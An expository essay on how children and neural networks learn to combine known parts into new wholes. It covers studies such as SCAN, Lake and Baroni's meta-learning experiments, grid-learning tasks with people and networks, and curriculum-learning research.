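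Alderete, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *The Development of Conceptual Compositionality in Children*, doubt that the task required real composition. Each screen carried a picture of its effect, so a child could combine a red screen and a starry screen to get red stars, without working out what happened to the car. This would also explain the failures, since combining a red screen and a blue one doesn't give an answer. The order in which a child applied a colour change and a pattern change also didn't matter.

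### The robot and the wizard

Alderete and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the order does matter. They showed 40 children, aged six to nine, cards with two black objects side by side. Earl the robot turned the second object pink, and Wally the wizard swapped the two objects. If a card shows a snake followed by a pentagon, Earl and then Wally turn it into a pink pentagon followed by a black snake. If Wally goes first, the card ends up with a black pentagon followed by a pink snake.

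All 40 children learned what each character did. In the test, a cloud hid the card after Earl's turn, and the children chose between the two possible results of both turns. Children older than seven and a half were right 75% of the time, and the younger ones 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Seven and a half is the sample's median age, so the experiment can't show when the ability appears. The younger children may also have combined the two powers in the wrong order, since the only wrong card showed the result of doing so. Earl always went first, so the correct card always had the pink object on the left. A child who remembered only that Earl makes the last object pink would have chosen the wrong card every time.

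Language raises a similar problem with order. In a row of blue, green, green and blue balls, "the second green ball" is the third ball. In 1982 Edward Matthei found that children between three and six often pointed to the second ball, which is green and second in the row. But two years later, Henry Hamburger and Stephen Crain found that four- to six-year-olds succeeded if they kept their eyes closed while they listened, so they couldn't start picking out balls before the phrase ended. The younger children's errors may therefore come from the demands of the task as much as from a missing ability.

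### Simpler combinations at younger ages

Much younger children can combine parts when there is less to keep track of. *Early emerging combinatorial thought* reports that infants learned made-up words for "one" and "two" by the end of their first year. When they heard "padu duck", where "padu" meant two, they looked more at a pair of ducks than at one duck or two balls. *The development of compositionality in language and thought* (Dautriche, 2026) argues that function application, the key computation behind such combinations, can already be observed in the first year, whereas infants begin to understand combinations of words in the second. However, in a version of the screen task that Piantadosi and colleagues ran in 2018, nine-month-olds learned the single screens but had difficulty combining them.

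Four- to six-year-olds can do something closer to arithmetic. *Origins of numbers* describes a study in which children learned from phrases such as "one gobi house" that "gobi" meant three. They then took "two gobi" to mean six, although nobody had told them to multiply.

Two other studies found signs of composition in children as young as five, but their tasks leave more room for simpler explanations. Tang, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Compositionality in Chinese Characters*, taught English-speaking children aged five to eight that characters for watery things, such as "river" and "sea", share a component. The children then chose which of two new characters meant "puddle". Across four components they were right 73% of the time, and a second group scored 77% when the component had moved from the left of the character to the right. The children could recognize a meaningful part in a new place, but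 the task didn't require them to combine its meaning with another part's.

Ciccione, Lubineau and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings*, asked 43 kindergarteners and 39 first-graders to continue curves such as a zigzag whose swings grew larger. About 40% of the kindergarteners and 44% of the first-graders drew continuations that went up and down, had the right shape, and grew or shrank correctly. But the children could see these properties combined on the page before they drew. Another group, who chose from six possible continuations instead of drawing, mostly continued a shrinking wave with one of constant height.

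### "Jump" and "jump twice"

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because they lack systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", but a network that has learned one sentence won't necessarily be able to handle the other.

Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned this argument into a test called SCAN. A network has to translate commands into sequences of actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In the best-known version, training includes many commands with verbs like "walk", but "jump" appears only by itself. The network is then tested on commands such as "jump twice" and "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

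*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports that an ordinary transformer made no errors on new commands of the kinds it had been trained on, but got 99% of the new "jump" commands wrong. Elman's network could extend "boy" to a new role because the word had appeared in many of the same places as "girl" and "Bob" during training. In the SCAN network's training, "jump" had appeared in none of the places where "walk" occurred, so the network had little basis for treating the two words alike, whereas an English speaker already knows that "jump" is a verb.

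To make the comparison fairer, Lake and Baroni gave 25 adults a made-up language. Some words stood for coloured circles, such as "dax" for red and "wif" for green. Others were functions. "Fep" repeated the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles, and "kiki" swapped what stood on either side of it. After 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, the adults gave exactly the right sequence 81% of the time, and 73% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples.

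Their mistakes followed patterns. About a quarter came from translating every word into one circle, as if "fep" were a colour too. They also often kept the circles in the order of the words when "kiki" required reversing them. In a separate experiment without any examples, 17 of 29 people guessed meanings that fit both habits and gave every word its own meaning. People therefore bring assumptions to a new language that usually help them but sometimes cause mistakes.

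### Practice across 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights to learn such languages. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means that the network practises learning new tasks instead of practising a single task. Each practice round, or episode, has its own language and works as follows:

1. A program invents a language by randomly giving some words colours and others functions.
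2. The network receives up to 14 examples from this language, together with a new phrase to translate.
3. The program compares the network's answer with a target answer and adjusts the weights.
4. The next episode uses a different language, in which the same words usually have other meanings.

A simplified, invented episode might look like this:

| Part of the episode | Phrase | Circles |
|---|---|---|
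| Example | wif | blue |
| Example | lug | yellow |
| Example | wif dax | blue, blue |
| New phrase | lug dax | The network should answer "yellow, yellow" |

In the next episode "dax" might mean green, so remembering that it doubled a colour doesn't help. The way to work out each word's meaning from the examples and use it in a new phrase stays the same across 100,000 episodes. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on the language that the adults had learned, which they had kept out of the practice set.

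The network from the most systematic of ten training runs translated every phrase correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it was right 82% of the time, and the adults 81%. It also made both of the adults' typical mistakes, but it treated functions as colours in 56% of its errors, compared with 24% of the adults' errors.

The resemblance in errors is less impressive because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make them. In some episodes, the target was a kind of wrong answer that people give, used about as often as people give it. Another version trained only on correct answers was more systematic than people are, so the high accuracy doesn't depend on training with errors.

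A similar method, in which researchers kept changing which words had which meanings during training, cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99% to 0.2%. An earlier version, described in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019), had already solved several of the SCAN tests.

### Does the practice build in the answer?

Critics can object that these networks have already practised the kind of generalization that the test measures. The test language is new, but in every practice episode the network has combined a word from one example with a function from another. Lake and Baroni largely accept this. They say that the method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, but that it won't by itself enable a network to handle kinds of episodes it hasn't practised.

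In the researchers' own tests, the network got every command wrong on a version of SCAN that required longer sequences of actions than those in training. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical form. But its error rate was under 1% on new words in familiar COGS structures.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks lack this ability fails despite the objection, since an ordinary transformer acquired it without any special machinery for handling symbols. But *Explainability Through Systematicity* points out that Fodor also made a theoretical argument, that the systematic character of thought is evidence of its language-like structure. A network that becomes systematic through specially designed practice doesn't answer that argument, because the practice, rather than the network's design, explains why it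 is systematic.

The adults also had decades of practice at following instructions, so it would be unfair to count practice only against the network, but no child gets 100,000 episodes with a new language in each. Lake and Baroni say their procedure isn't a realistic account of development, though they suggest that children may also get better at combining words by learning many of them. *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* describes a more lifelike sequence, in which a simulated learner first carried out only the sentences it had practised and later carried out new combinations of the same words.

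### Language models

Large language models get practice at combining known parts from ordinary text, which contains many new combinations of familiar words. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, tested two older models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on a game in which an animal's colour gives its column on a grid and its species gives its row. The prompt gave the positions of 9 of the 25 coloured animals, and the models did well at placing the other 16, although nobody had trained them for this game. They did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that colour alone no longer gave the column and species alone no longer gave the row.

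*Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* found that language models, small recurrent networks and adults all generalized more systematically when they learned made-up languages whose words had more regular parts.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni still considered it an open question whether GPT-4 was systematic. The strongest models of 2026 have produced proofs of open problems, which combine known definitions, results and methods in ways that nobody has before. These proofs show that the models can make new combinations, but not how reliably they do so, because nobody can list which combinations their training text contained, and they may still make mistakes on some easy ones, as they do in long multiplication.

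### Rows, columns and diagonals

The grid game comes from an experiment by Dekker and colleagues on whether the choice and order of examples affect how well people combine what they have learned. The adult participants dragged a pirate to the place indicated by a coloured shape, and found out the right place for only 9 of the 25 coloured shapes. In one layout, colour and shape gave the column and row. In the other, they gave the direction and distance from the centre.

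In the first experiment, some people saw one full row and one full column of the grid, so that only colour or only shape changed within each set. Others saw the two diagonals, where both changed at once. In the second experiment, everyone learned from a row and a column, but some people saw all of one before the other, while others saw them mixed together. The same comparisons used rings and spokes in the wheel layout.

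The table shows the share of people and networks that generalized, meaning that in the second half of the experiment their answers to untaught shapes fit the right rule better than random guessing. It leaves out people who had not learned the nine taught places.

| Layout and examples | People | Standard networks | Networks with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one feature changing at a time | 73% | 0% | 83% |
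| Grid, both changing at once | 34% | 39% | 52% |
| Wheel, one feature changing at a time | 84% | 0% | 90% |
| Wheel, both changing at once | 70% | 0% | 14% |
| Grid, row and column separate | 81% | 2% | 81% |
| Grid, row and column mixed | 60% | 0% | 75% |
| Wheel, ring and spoke separate | 92% | 21% | 84% |
| Wheel, ring and spoke mixed | 80% | 23% | 72% |

Only the second experiment isolates the effect of order, because the two groups in the first also saw different examples. Seeing the row and column separately helped people on the grid. On the wheel, the difference was smaller. The difference in how many people generalized was just short of statistically significant, though people who saw the separate order also did better on a finer measure of their answers.

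The standard networks learned the nine taught places well. They had outputs for moving sideways, up and down, around the centre and away from it, and many mixtures of these movements fit the nine examples. As with plus and quus, the examples alone didn't determine which mixture works elsewhere.

Dekker and colleagues then added a second set of weights that act as gates. A gate opens when an input and an output change together from one trial to the next. For example, if only the colour changes and the right place moves only sideways, the gate between colour and sideways movement opens. The network can then learn that connection without involving the others. With these gates, the networks generalized about as well as people in most conditions, but much worse than people on the wheel when both features changed at once, so people must have some other way to learn from such examples.

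People may also learn the two parts one at a time. About 38% seemed to pass through a stage where they had worked out what one feature meant but not the other.

### When mixing works better

Grouping examples doesn't always help. Russin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people learned to sort lines into two categories. When only length mattered, people learned better if they saw one category at a time. When the answer depended on length and angle together, so that no simple rule worked, they learned better if the categories were mixed.

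The researchers reproduced both effects in a single network. When it learned by changing its weights, mixed examples worked better, because when examples were grouped, learning the second group overwrote much of what it had learned from the first (catastrophic forgetting). But after practice on many small tasks, the network could also infer a rule from examples in its input without changing its weights, and then grouped examples worked better. If there was no simple rule, it made more errors, which led to more weight changes, and mixed examples worked better again.

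The practice tasks all had simple rules and grouped examples, so the network's advantage with grouped examples came from its training. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had no such training, but they also did better at the grid game when the examples in the prompt were grouped. The explanation fits the human results well, though it is unclear how much of people's difficulty with grouped examples comes from forgetting.

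### Learning addition in steps

School arithmetic usually starts with single digits and moves to longer numbers. A model by Lozano Iglesias, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Towards a curriculum for neural networks to simulate symbolic arithmetic*, seems to show why. One part of the model computes the last digit of a single-digit sum, another computes the carry, and a third combines their results. For 35 + 47, the first part gives 2 for 5 + 7 and 7 for 3 + 4, the second gives a carry of 1 for 5 + 7, and the third should combine these into 82.

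The researchers trained some models in steps, starting with the two single-digit parts, and others on whole problems with all the parts learning at once. Both groups had a million training repetitions. Only the models trained in steps learned to add. Like people, they made more mistakes on sums with a carry and on larger sums. The mistakes on larger sums may simply reflect practice, because small sums came up more often in training.

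The two kinds of training differed in more than order. In the step-by-step version, each of the first two parts was trained on its own right answers, such as "carry" or "no carry". In the other version, those parts learned only from errors in the final sum. The step-by-step models therefore got feedback on every step, much like Papazov and colleagues' grid networks, and this may matter more than the order. A fairer test would give both versions the same answers for each part and change only the order.

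The model also depends heavily on its design. Its last part only multiplies digits by fixed weights and adds them up, so it has no exact way to handle 58 + 47, where the carry from the ones column turns the 9 in the tens column into a 0 and produces a second carry. The test problems never required a second carry because all their sums were below 100.

### Starting small

In 1993, Elman made the best-known case for beginning with simple material. He trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in sentences, many of which had clauses inside other clauses. A network trained on the full mixture from the start failed to learn the grammar. One trained on simple sentences first, with complex ones added gradually, succeeded. So did one trained on the full mixture whose memory was at first limited to a few words. Elman suggested that young children's limited memory might help them learn language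 in the same way, by keeping them from taking in complex sentences before they are ready.

In 1999, however, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks learned well from simple and complex sentences mixed together, and that starting with simple ones gave no advantage. Starting with simple sentences even harmed learning when the sentences were made more like real language, in which a verb's meaning limits which nouns can go with it. These limits help a network work out which words belong together even when they are far apart.

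Training networks on short sentences first had mixed results in a recent test. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, trained networks on 96 artificial languages with different word orders. Some networks were given sentences of three to eight words in random order, while others started with three-word sentences and moved up one word at a time. Starting with short sentences made an LSTM better at predicting sentences of 11 to 20 words but worse at predicting those of 9 or 10. It also made all three types of network worse at detecting a verb that didn't fit its sentence. The transformer's accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, and the plain recurrent network's from 77% to 63%.

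Forgetting may be part of the cause, since three-quarters of the sentences in the last stage had eight words and each shorter length made up only 5%. Length is also a crude guide to difficulty, because a short sentence can have a complicated structure.

### When an early lesson pays off

Starting with simple tasks has worked better when those tasks use skills that the later task needs. Neuroscience News' *Kindergarten for AI* describes work by David Hocker, Christine Constantinople and Cristina Savin, published as *Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks*. They trained recurrent networks on a wagering task that rats had learned, in which good decisions depend on tracking hidden conditions over a long time. Networks that first practised simpler tasks involving parts of this skill learned faster and were more likely to use the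 rats' strategy, which ordinary training failed to produce.

*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar benefit. Networks needed fewer trials to learn three complex kinds of choice if they had already learned a simple one, and fewer still if they had then learned to choose between risky options. But these figures include only the trials on the final task, so they don't show that total training was shorter.

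More training can partly replace a good order. In an experiment described in *The limitations of automatically generated curricula for continual learning*, a network scored close to chance on one task unless it had first practised another. Doubling the training let the network learn the task without that preparation, though not as well as with it. Order should therefore matter most to a learner with little time or few examples, and so more to a child in school than to a large language model.

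A lesson can also get in the way, as when small language models lost some of their skill with text problems by practising on graphs afterwards. Even starting with a genuine part of the final task can do harm. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* found that both animals and recurrent networks settled on a poor strategy, which was hard to unlearn, if they began with only one kind of trial from a complex task. The strategy had worked well enough for those first trials, just as borrowing from the leftmost column works well enough for two-column subtraction.
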